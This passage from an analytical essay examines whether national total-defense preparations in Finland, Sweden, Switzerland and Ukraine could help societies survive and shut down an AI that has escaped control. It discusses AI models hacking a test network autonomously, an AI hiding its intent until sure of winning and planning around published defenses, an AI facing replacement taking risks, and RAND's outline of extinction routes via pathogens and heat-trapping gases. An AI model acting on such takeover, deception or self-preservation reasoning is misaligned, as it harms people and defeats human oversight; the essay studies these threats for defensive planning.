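| Call-up registers | Current addresses, mail or phones | Radio announcements, reporting in person | Yes, in Ukraine in 2022, mostly with volunteers |
| Stock management | Lists of sites, ordering software, staff, trucks | Counting by hand, paper delivery notes | Finland has practiced fast delivery, which is a different skill |
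| Fuel pumps | Electricity, pump controls, a way to pay | Generators at selected stations | Finland has a pilot in one region |
| Payments | Electricity, tills, networks, bank data | Cash, offline cards, emergency accounts | Cash every day, the others only partly |
| Warning systems | Working sirens, a control network, phones | Sirens triggered by hand, FM radio | Partly, through regular siren tests |
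| Military command | Radios, satellite links, digital maps | Field telephones, messengers, orders given in advance | Yes, in Ukraine |
| Household information | Internet or a mobile network | Printed guides, battery radios | Sweden has mailed a guide to every household |

Calling people up requires a register, even by letter. In 2015 the Finnish Defence Forces mailed about 900,000 reservists a letter about their role in a crisis. Letters still arrive when phones are down, but someone has to print the addresses first. Switzerland called up medical soldiers by text message in March 2020, which is faster but also requires a working phone network. A radio announcement can reach people without a register, provided they already know where to report. Ukraine's territorial defense filled its ranks in 2022 largely with walk-in volunteers, who were not necessarily the people it needed. A printed register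 in every town would help if it were kept up to date.

In September 2025, Finland rehearsed sending medicines and medical supplies from an EU reserve to Norway. The goods were ready to leave within the 12 hours allowed, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency. In another exercise, in Oulu, more than 500 people from four countries responded to a simulated radiation emergency. Both exercises tested logistics and cooperation, but not whether staff could find and release goods without computers.

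The clearest plan covers grocery shops and fuel stations. The project mentioned earlier, TOIMIVA, should eventually give backup power to about 300 shops and 120 stations, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues* (2025). Each shop would have to serve nearly 19,000 people on average. The agency wants everyone to have such a shop within 50 kilometers, or 150 in very sparsely populated areas, and a fuel station within 150 to 250, though a driver at the outer limit would use most of a tank on the round trip.

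But the network doesn't exist yet outside the pilot in Kymenlaakso. In April 2026 the agency was still inviting bids to study whether a national version was feasible (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, *Toteutettavuustutkimus*, 2026). It will build the rest only as its funding allows.

Finland is also replacing its emergency power plant. Demokraatti's *Huoltovarmuuskeskus etsii hylättyjä sähkövoimalaitoksia hätävaraksi* (2026) reports that the agency's contract for the coal plant at Meri-Pori ends in late 2026 and that the agency is looking for retired plants to bring back into reserve. The agency would like as many as possible, in different parts of the country, because several plants would survive a crisis better than one. If they aren't ready when the contract ends, Finland will have a gap in its reserve.

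Sirens are simple machines, but staff usually set them off through a control network. Finland tests its sirens every month, Sweden four times a year and Switzerland every February. These tests mainly show that the sirens sound when the network is working. In Switzerland, people can also trigger fixed sirens by hand on site. After hearing a siren, people need a radio or a phone to find out what has happened.

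Switzerland's emergency radio broadcasts on ordinary FM, strongly enough to reach people in shelters, where phones often have no signal. Listeners need only a cheap battery radio, with no account, app or software update. The government plans to shut the service down, which makes sense if few people still own an FM radio and most have a smartphone. But the replacements are mainly digital, and the old transmitters would still be useful if AI had made phones unreliable. The studio and transmitters would need protection to ensure that the broadcasts are genuine.

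Sweden's household advice depends less on computers than Finland's. In late 2024, Sweden mailed every household a printed booklet on what to do in a crisis or war. Finland put its guide online, though 72 tuntia, the website for its three-day recommendation, offers a brochure to download and print. The chair of Finland's Media Pool, a group of media companies within the supply network, argues that news should reach people in both print and digital form during a crisis.

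Armies probably have the most practice working without their best equipment, because opponents have long jammed radios and cut cables. Ukrainian units use wired field telephones where a radio signal would give away their position. A commander who has agreed on a plan in advance can also keep fighting for a while without orders. But messengers can't replace the shared digital map that a large army uses to coordinate thousands of drones, so an army that lost the map would still fight, but much less well.

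### Cash, cards and emergency accounts

The Nordic countries have largely given up cash. TechRound reports that only one in ten Finns still uses it as their main way to pay. Finland has no domestic card system, and several of its banks run their core systems abroad, so even everyday purchases may depend on undersea cables. *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions* (Välimäki, 2023) explains that the authorities long warned about this without success. Some opponents wanted to protect the cables instead of paying for duplicate systems. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed their minds, and parliament took only weeks to pass a law in the summer of 2022.

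The law created a national emergency account system, which works as follows:

1. Banks regularly send information on customers' accounts and debit cards to Finland's Financial Stability Authority.
2. If a bank can no longer reach its account data or process payments, the government can activate the system.
3. The bank's customers can then receive money, make transfers within Finland, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain ATMs, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*.
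4. When the bank recovers, its customers' accounts move back.

The Bank of Finland runs a separate arrangement for payments between banks and can activate it without waiting for the government. Välimäki says the bank introduced a basic version first and left full testing and automation for later, which was unusual for a central bank but reasonable with a war nearby.

This is a real fallback if one bank fails, or if the links to other countries do. It is less convincing if computers fail generally, since it is itself a computer system that needs power, networks and recent data. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Securing daily payments* warns that all banks may have to reduce service while the system is in use. Its designers probably didn't consider that an AI system might quietly alter balances at a bank. If that happened, the bank's next report could carry the false balances into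 the backup. This is an inference. Older copies would help if the authority kept them and someone noticed the changes in time.

In the first of three joint emergency exercises in 2025, Finnish banks, other financial companies and authorities rehearsed raising their preparedness and working together, according to Finance Finland's *Finnish financial sector and authorities tested their ability to operate*. That is useful, but moving a bank's customers to emergency accounts and letting them buy food would be a much harder test.

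Offline card payments can cover a shorter disruption. If a shop loses its connection to the card network, its terminal can store payments and send them later. Finance Finland's *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025) gives a rough estimate that this could work for about a week. The estimate assumes that the shop has electricity and a working till, so it does not apply to the three-week power cut described earlier.

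Shops can take card payments offline in two ways. In the first, the customer inserts a physical card and enters a PIN, and the chip approves or declines the purchase. The bank that issued the card bears the risk, but the chip has a secret spending limit that the bank can't raise until the connection returns, and some debit cards don't allow offline payments at all. In the second, the shop also accepts phones and contactless cards but loses the money if the account turns out to be empty. Up to 78% of payments at Finnish terminals are now contactless, so a shop that insisted on chips and PINs would require many customers to change how they pay, though it might not lose many of them.

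Finance Finland, which represents banks and insurers, wants to leave these preparations largely to the market and considers Estonia's legislation on the subject far from ideal. In Sweden, the central bank and the industry jointly committed to offline payments, which they aim to make available for food, medicine and fuel by July 1, 2026. Swedish authorities also advise people to keep at least a week's worth of cash at home, in different denominations, and to use cash from time to time. The advice to use cash is the most interesting by Shelby's standard, because it keeps shops and customers in practice.

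Cash is the only one of these methods that works without electricity. But people must have withdrawn it beforehand, and the shop needs change and a cashier who can add up the bill by hand. People who keep a week's worth of cash will also run out after that unless their wages are paid in cash.

### How the four countries are adopting AI

The four countries are now adding AI to these systems. Ukraine has gone furthest because it is at war. Some of its drones use AI to keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. In September 2025 the government added an AI assistant to Diia, its app for public services, and the first service the assistant offered was issuing income certificates.

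In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI system fly a Gripen E fighter, one of Sweden's most important weapons, in simulated long-range combat with a human pilot on board. Swiss army experts advised against using software from the American data company Palantir, partly because the US government might gain access to the army's data, the magazine Republik reported in December 2025. In 2025, Swiss universities also released Apertus, an open language model that anyone can run on their own computers.

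In Finland, Manner sees a role for AI in predicting problems, managing incidents and making critical services more efficient. The agency's director general, Janne Känkänen, writes in the same review that dependence on AI and automation increases both efficiency and vulnerability. Finnish banks already use AI against fraud. At Danske Bank, the manager responsible says people keep the main role and AI never decides alone, according to Finanssiala's *Joukkuepeliä rikollisuutta vastaan* (2026). This is reassuring about mistakes in individual cases, but by Shelby's test the bank would also need enough staff to catch fraud at an acceptable rate without the AI.

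So far, most of these systems supplement older methods. The Gripen still has a pilot, and Ukrainians can still get certificates in other ways. The systems would gradually become indispensable as pilots flew less and offices closed. AI could also undo some of the safety these countries gain by spreading responsibility widely. Finland's ministries and Switzerland's cantons can act separately, but if they all relied on models from the same two or three companies, one failure could affect all of them at once. Shelby makes this point about banks, none of which can tell on its own how many others share its supplier.

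### Why networked fallbacks are the weak point

A backup on the same network as the main system protects against accidents better than against an intelligent opponent, who can look for the backup and disable it too. The hackers who cut off Ukraine's electricity in 2015 also sought out and switched off the backup power at control centers.

AI systems can now carry out this kind of intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according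 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real power company with alert staff would be harder to break into, though many small organizations have nobody watching their networks at night. The models were also following instructions, so the result shows their ability, not any wish to escape control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

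Finland's critical companies may not be ready for such opponents, because their cyber defenses have barely improved since 2022. Their suppliers may be even less prepared. Helsingin seudun kauppakamari's *Kysely jäsenyrityksiltä* (2026), a survey of companies around Helsinki, found that small firms were poorly prepared for emergencies. This could also weaken the preparations of larger firms that depend on them, such as a supermarket that has a good generator but relies on a small company to repair its freezers.

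Disconnecting the fallback works best for information that changes slowly, because a disconnected copy goes out of date. A list of warehouses may be good for a year, so it makes sense to keep site lists, repair manuals and reservists' addresses on paper or on drives in a safe. Fast-changing information such as bank balances, which can be wrong within hours, is much harder to protect this way. For payments, it might be better to have cash and a rule for how much credit each household gets than to try to preserve every balance.

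### By design, by accident or only on paper

The parts designed to work without computers tend to be old or very simple. Examples are Switzerland's blast doors, hand-cranked ventilation and FM emergency radio, Sweden's printed booklet, and the cash that Swedes keep at home. Their designers were thinking of bombs and power cuts, but the same features would work against an AI that had disabled or taken over the networks. Finland's emergency accounts are designed to work without a particular bank or foreign connections, but they still need computers.

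Other parts are independent only because nobody has automated them yet. Reservists live near the places they might have to guard, a shopkeeper knows which customers will pay their debts, and an old substation has breakers that a person can close by hand. These parts may be the largest share of what people would actually use, and they could disappear quietly, as Apoteket's duty to supply medicine did in Sweden.

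Some capacity is independent of computers and AI only in theory. Finland's national network of shops and fuel stations is still a plan. Grain stocks exist, but they also belong in this category if the staff who manage them have never released any without their software. So does any AI system whose only fallback is a person who used to do the job. The simplest test is to switch the system off for a day, without telling staff the date in advance, and see who can still do the work.

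## How could total defense help after a loss of control over AI?

Total defense could help even before recovery starts. If people can manage for a while without the systems that an uncontrolled AI runs on, a government can more easily switch those systems off. The four countries built their reserves for other emergencies, so any claim about using them against AI is an inference.

### What a shutdown might involve

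Shutting down an AI is technically fairly simple if it runs only in data centers that people can find and reach, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). If it has spread further, or nobody is sure where it is, the authorities may have to switch off much more.

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that very little of it deals with what to do afterward, and proposes a two-step response framework. The first step is containment, which can mean depriving the AI of data centers, networks, robots, factories or electricity. The second is "threat neutralization", which permanently removes the AI. People can't safely restore those resources until the second step is complete, because the AI could use them again.

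Gruetzemacher distinguishes three classes of incident by how drastic a response they call for:

- **Class 0:** Limited measures are enough, such as closer monitoring or shutting down a single data center.
- **Class 1:** The authorities restrict important infrastructure, for instance by closing groups of data centers, cutting networks or recalling robots.
- **Class 2:** The authorities shut down critical infrastructure on a large scale, including power and factories. This would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humans are about to lose power over their own future.

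The right way to start a shutdown depends on whether the AI is working against people. If AI systems are only disrupting one another, automatic circuit breakers may be enough, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. If an AI resists, officials would have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they were sure it had worked. Whoever has to authorize each step may hesitate if the country isn't ready.

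Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to build two kinds of resilience. The first preserves people's physical ability to stop an AI. For example, power stations could have shutdown controls that work only by hand, and robots could stop unless humans regularly renewed their permission to run. These measures are meant to make regaining control possible, though with heavy losses, where it would otherwise be impossible. Some writers, however, think no precaution would work against a superintelligent AI.

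The second kind is the ability to survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. Food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Medicines and energy, including natural gas for cold countries in winter, come next. Finland already stores grain, fuel and medicines, though for other reasons.

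Total defense provides much less of the first kind. The best example of it is probably the Ukrainian substations where crews could still close breakers by hand in 2015. Gruetzemacher also warns against designing infrastructure protection with only human attackers in mind, which these four countries have largely done.

### When is a shutdown worth ordering?

Gruetzemacher suggests that a measure such as a shutdown makes sense once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. This is a sensible starting point, but a shutdown can't undo harm already done, so a government has to compare the harm a shutdown would do with the harm still to come, which it can only estimate.

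A simple rule is to order the shutdown if

*chance of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the shutdown*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm and the shutdown would cause 20. The shutdown is worth ordering if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. If food stocks, backup power and practiced staff reduce the harm from the shutdown to 5 units, the threshold falls to 5%.

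Now suppose that advisers in two countries face the same AI, have the same evidence, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The expected loss from doing nothing is 10. An unprepared government, which would lose 20 from a shutdown, should wait, while a prepared one, which would lose 5, should act. If the AI is spreading, the unprepared government may not be convinced until a shutdown no longer works.

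The rule assumes that a shutdown is certain to succeed. If it succeeds only half the time, both thresholds double, to 40% without preparation and 10% with it, which is still a fourfold difference.

The result also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If people value avoiding extinction at 10,000 instead of 100, the thresholds fall to 0.2% and 0.05%, and even an unprepared government should shut everything down on a slight suspicion. By this arithmetic, preparation matters most for catastrophes that are terrible but limited. But leaders probably don't reason this way, because they would certainly be blamed for people who froze during a shutdown and might never get credit for preventing a catastrophe. Reducing the visible harm from a shutdown could therefore matter to them even when extinction is possible.

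### Days of stock and days of shutdown

A shutdown does more harm with every day that the power or the networks stay off. Gruetzemacher warns that slow neutralization could increase the damage considerably, and that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages.

To add time to the example, suppose each day of shutdown does 0.5 units of harm while stocks last and 3 units after they run out. One country has stocks for 4 days and another for 30. These numbers are also invented.

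| Days needed to remove the AI | Cost with 4 days of stock | Cost with 30 days of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 80 | 15 |
| 40 | 110 | 45 |

Because the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the harm from a shutdown is also the threshold, in percent, for ordering one. If removing the AI takes 10 days, the thresholds are 20% and 5%, as before. If it takes 40 days, the country with little stock shouldn't order a shutdown even if it is certain the catastrophe would otherwise happen, because the shutdown would do more harm than the catastrophe. The other country should still order one if the chance of catastrophe is above 45%.

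Nobody knows how long recovery would take. Ukraine's recoveries from attacks by human hackers give a rough idea. Restoring a mobile network took several days, and restoring power companies' control systems took months. Recovery from an AI that resisted removal might take longer. Finland's five months of fuel seem useful by comparison, but the two weeks that Swedish civil bodies must manage on their own seem short.

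The essential supply that runs out first can limit how long a country copes with a shutdown. A waterworks could stop after three days if its generator has no more fuel, even if the country has nine months of grain. A government deciding on a shutdown would need to know which supply would run out first, and when, but a national average can hide this.

Some measures might last for years. Gruetzemacher notes that the surest way to keep an AI contained is to leave some restrictions in place, for instance by restoring power but keeping networks off until people have replaced the equipment, but doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. No stockpile would last through years of restrictions, so people would need fallbacks such as cash, paper registers and manual controls, which can keep working for as long as people maintain them and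 know how to use them.

### More false alarms

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If a government acts at exactly a 20% chance of catastrophe, four out of five shutdowns will be unnecessary, compared with 19 out of 20 at a 5% chance. In the example, the shutdowns needed to prevent one catastrophe do the same total harm in both cases, since five shutdowns at 20 each and twenty at 5 each both add up to 100. But the prepared country would spend far more time in unnecessary shutdowns.

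Repeated false alarms would also use up stockpiles. A country with 30 days of stock would have nothing left after three 10-day shutdowns if it couldn't restock in between. People might also stop cooperating. Shopkeepers who extended credit during several weeks without card payments may refuse to do so again if the AI turned out to be harmless.

For Class 2, Gruetzemacher would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. Automatic circuit breakers are mostly unsuitable there because a false alarm would do so much harm. But Gruetzemacher concedes that strong evidence may be hard to get quickly. With its stocks in place, a prepared government could partly solve this problem by ordering a smaller, less harmful shutdown early, while the evidence was still weak, and investigating before deciding whether to go further.

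### Officials rehearse an AI crisis

The American research organization RAND has had officials and analysts rehearse decisions of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in the spring of 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

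In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

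Much of the discussion was about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want China in an international coalition. If it was an AI, the two countries would have to work together quickly to lock down networks.

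Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

Most total defense measures would also be no-regret measures, useful even if control over AI is never lost, though this is an inference and not a finding of the exercise. A town needs water whether China, terrorists or an AI stopped the pumps. Finland's emergency law depends more on what has stopped working than on the cause. A government with such a system could start delivering fuel and food while its intelligence services still disagreed about who or what was responsible.

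The participants knew little about how much damage a shutdown would do. In every run they questioned whether the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They also asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect society and the economy. Without an estimate of the damage from a shutdown, they couldn't have used the calculation above to work out a threshold, even if they had known the chance of catastrophe.

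In the second half, participants in all four runs expected the AI to have damaged critical infrastructure so badly that recovery might be hard. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that ordinary communications would probably be unreliable too.

Some participants thought civilians should take on tasks like those of civil defense, including destroying machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed to resolve the crisis. A country with total defense has an advantage here because many of its civilians already have training and belong to organizations that can give them more useful work.

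Many participants thought existing capabilities were inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. They therefore considered preparation before the crisis crucial. But Smith and colleagues decided how far the AI had spread when they wrote the scenario, so this pessimism partly reflects the setup. Because no group played a well-prepared country, the exercise also can't show how much preparation would have helped. RAND has suggested testing this in later runs.

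The choice of participants may also have influenced the discussion. RAND invited current officials from defense, diplomacy, finance, commerce and intelligence. People who run shelters, water utilities or food warehouses might have spent less time on who was to blame and more on how long supplies would last.

### Could preparation deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience could deter an AI from trying to take control. A threat to shut down networks or power is not credible if everyone knows that the country would starve. If people could survive the shutdown, an AI planning a takeover would have to expect that they might carry it out, which would make its plan more likely to fail.

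Total defense was always partly meant to deter human enemies by making an invasion look slow and expensive. This applies less well to AI, because deterrence requires a system that plans ahead, knows about the preparations and cares about the risk of failure. It can't work on systems that cause harm by accident. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks even so, since it would have little to lose. No experiment has shown that food stocks affect how an AI behaves, so deterrence is a poor reason to buy them. At most, it could be an added benefit of stocks that a country wants for other reasons.

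### Keeping people alive and services ready to restart

Even a successful shutdown would leave people without services they need, and an AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that such a catastrophe need not be permanent, and they distinguish three outcomes that would be: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Whether a catastrophe leads to one of these depends partly on which people, knowledge, equipment and institutions survive.

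They express this with a formula. Let *Q* be the chance that people avoid all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. Then

*chance of a permanent outcome = chance of a catastrophe × (1 − Q) + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 80%. The first part of the formula is then 2%. Raising *Q* to 90% reduces this to 1%, as would halving the chance of the catastrophe. Total defense works mainly by raising *Q*. It does less to reduce the last part of the formula, which includes cases where people gradually hand over control without any disaster.

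Sienicki and Sienicki point out that *Q* alone is not a good measure of success. If a country prevents the milder catastrophes, the remaining ones will be worse on average, so *Q* will fall even though people are safer. A country should therefore not neglect prevention just because its recovery plans look good.

Stocks, shelters and basic medical care keep people alive, but restarting services also requires people to look after idle equipment. If a government switched off the power in January to contain an AI, every cold city would need people to drain its heating pipes within days, as workers did in Kyiv. Switzerland's civil protection service and Ukraine's repair crews are used to this sort of work, but both would need more people to cover a whole country at once.

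Computers would probably come back slowly. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting them in a limited "safe mode" until people have checked that the threat is gone. During that time, even with electricity, hospitals might have no patient records and shops might be unable to take card payments. A reserve of spare parts would help, as would technicians who can find the right manual on paper.

These people also have to work together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can still have the equipment and expertise it needs but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. One failure can also prolong another. If the phones are down, repair crews don't know where to go, so the phones stay down longer. Finland's industry pools and defense courses could help because the people in them already know one another. But several backups are no better than one if they all rely on the same network.

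Total defense would give AI policy something it mostly lacks, which is a way to meet people's basic needs during a long disruption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes society's resilience as another layer of protection when technical safeguards fail. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks and teaching people to judge what they see in the media. These measures could prevent or limit particular kinds of harm, but they wouldn't help people get food if payment systems were down for a month.

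A fast recovery can still be a bad one. Gruetzemacher argues that restoring infrastructure is not enough if the recovery concentrates power or leaves people unable to change course later. Total defense may help prevent these outcomes because municipalities, companies and voluntary groups keep their own responsibilities in a crisis. But it can also concentrate power, since a long emergency gives governments extra powers that they may be slow to give up.

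### Dependence can make a system hard to switch off

People may hesitate to switch off an AI system long before it threatens civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organization can have the legal right to stop a system, and staff at the machine, but still be unable to stop it in practice because the organization has no other way to do the work. Switching the system off would leave patients untreated or halt shipments.

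They list six things that affect whether people can interrupt a dangerous process involving AI. People need to be able to find it, see what it is doing and isolate it, and somebody needs the authority to act. It also matters how much society depends on the process and whether there are independent fallbacks. Total defense can do little to help people find, observe or isolate the process, which requires experts in AI and computer networks. It mainly helps by making society less dependent on the process and by providing independent fallbacks.

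It can take months for an organization to stop using an AI model. On February 27, 2026, the US Defense Department announced that it would phase out Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, over six months, according to Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The reason was a contract dispute, not a loss of control. Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for every lawful purpose.

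It missed that deadline. In September, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department stopped using Claude only in early October, more than seven months after the announcement, partly because the model was part of several different systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Staff had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system, according to Scientific American.

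The department could presumably have cut off Claude in a day if Claude had been dangerous, but the people using it would then have had to work without it. The department also had an easier task than a country recovering from a loss of control would have, because it was replacing Claude with AIs from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its experience therefore doesn't show whether people could have done the work themselves. A shutdown that covered many models at once might leave no other AI to switch to.

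### Why people may not go back by themselves

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether people can return to their old way of working if an AI system becomes dangerous. Each worker in the model does a task either with AI or alone. Work done with AI has a fixed value, while work done alone has a value equal to the worker's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Skill improves with practice and declines when the worker relies on AI. From time to time, workers look at a colleague and may copy that person's way of working, especially if it brings better results.

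In this model, a population of experts takes up AI only if the AI's value is above 1, meaning that it beats expert work. Going back is much harder because, once everybody relies on AI and has lost their skill, a person who tries to work alone starts as a beginner and has little to show colleagues. With Lambiotte's standard settings, such people can win others over only if the AI's value falls below 0.32. At any value between 0.32 and 1, a population stays in whichever state it started in, expert or dependent.

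If workers relearn skills twice as fast, they return at a higher value, 0.49. How fast they lost their skills doesn't change this threshold. For a country that wants its workers to be able to return, good training courses and experienced teachers may therefore matter as much as slowing the decline. Lambiotte also found that two populations with the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how much of that skill belongs to people who still work without AI. For example, the average score of a hospital's staff might not show whether anyone on the night shift can still calculate a dose.

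The model describes people who choose freely whether to use AI, but in an emergency shutdown everyone would have to work without it at once, with whatever skills they had left. The model is more useful for explaining why organizations might not maintain these skills on their own. As long as the AI works well, workers who practice without it look less productive than their colleagues, so few people will copy them.

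A state can pay for that practice, as total defense already does for soldiers and rescue workers. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another mathematical model and recommends "fire drills" in which people work without AI. In that model, when the AI was highly capable, doing 20% of tasks this way, or one day in a five-day week, preserved 92% more human capability than having no such rule. The paper also concludes that a society that has completely handed over an ability to AI can't get it back through policy alone if the AI is lost. Neither model has been checked against a real workforce, so the exact percentages mean little.

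One day a week is also far more practice than total defense requires of most people in peacetime. Conscripts train full time for months, but after that a Swiss soldier's repeat course takes only about three weeks, or 6% of a year, and most civilians take part in exercises much less often, if at all. Few hospitals or power companies would accept a rule that all their staff practice one day a week. They could more easily keep a small group in practice and have its members teach the others after a shutdown. How well this worked would depend on whether they could teach enough people before stocks ran out. If fuel would last five months and a skill took a year to relearn, the country would have to start with enough experts to cover the other seven months.

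## When would total defense be of no use against AI?

Stockpiles and trained people give a country time, but time only helps if people can use it to regain control. They couldn't if an AI had killed them or had become too powerful to remove. They might also lose control so slowly that nobody ever thought to use the stockpiles.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that nothing would help. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) takes up the book's central point, that people must give such an AI the right goals on the "first critical try". An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. One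 with the wrong goals would therefore have reasons to take control, and afterwards it would not let anyone stop or reprogram it. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody would be able to apply the lessons of this one.

The argument is especially damaging to total defense. An invader in 1970 had to guess where Sweden kept its grain, but a superintelligence could read everything these countries have published about their preparations, work out much of the rest from delivery records, and plan around it. It could also behave well until it was sure of winning, so there might be no warning period in which to clear out shelters or call up reservists.

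Occupied countries have often recovered because the occupier ran out of money, soldiers or patience. But Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI's abilities grow much faster than people's. A resistance movement that was too weak at the start would fall further behind over time.

This seems right for an AI that powerful, and storing more grain would not change that. But the argument doesn't show that every loss of control would involve such an AI. Growiec and Prettner write about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A less capable system could escape control earlier, do great damage and still lose, and people could learn from that. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters could reply that a sensible AI would wait until it was strong enough, but, as Gruetzemacher notes, an AI facing replacement might not wait.

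The gap between AI and human abilities would stop growing if people cut off the AI's computers and electricity early enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether dangerous abilities would arrive gradually, with failures that people survive, or in one jump.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst case is. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from over 95% for Yudkowsky to under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A government that put the chance of a hopeless case at 30% would still have the other 70% to plan for. It should spend heavily on preventing the hopeless case and still keep its grain reserves.

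### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, dispersed and adaptable, and then tried to disprove this. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

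Nuclear war ranked as the least likely of the three methods to succeed. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

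Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. But the researchers concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

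The third method was deliberate heating of the planet, a malicious form of geoengineering. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move toward the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

So RAND did not rule out extinction by pathogens or by greenhouse gases. It did find that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

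- the aim of killing everyone,
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants,
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing,
- the ability to carry on after society had collapsed and people no longer supported it.

Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the study as finding that extinction is unlikely at present, but that an AI with the right access and instructions could cause considerable devastation.

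These findings are less comforting for a country than for the species. If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, Finland would have about 560 inhabitants left. RAND would count that as survival, but 560 people could not run Finland's power grid or use most of what is in its warehouses.

Total defense would also do little against the two methods that RAND considered most dangerous, pathogens and extreme heat. Isolation protects people from a pathogen, but a town that depends on deliveries from a national stockpile is not isolated. No stock would last through centuries of extreme heat. Shelters and grain are more useful in a nuclear war, but if harvests failed, people could need food for years, far longer than Finland's stocks would last.

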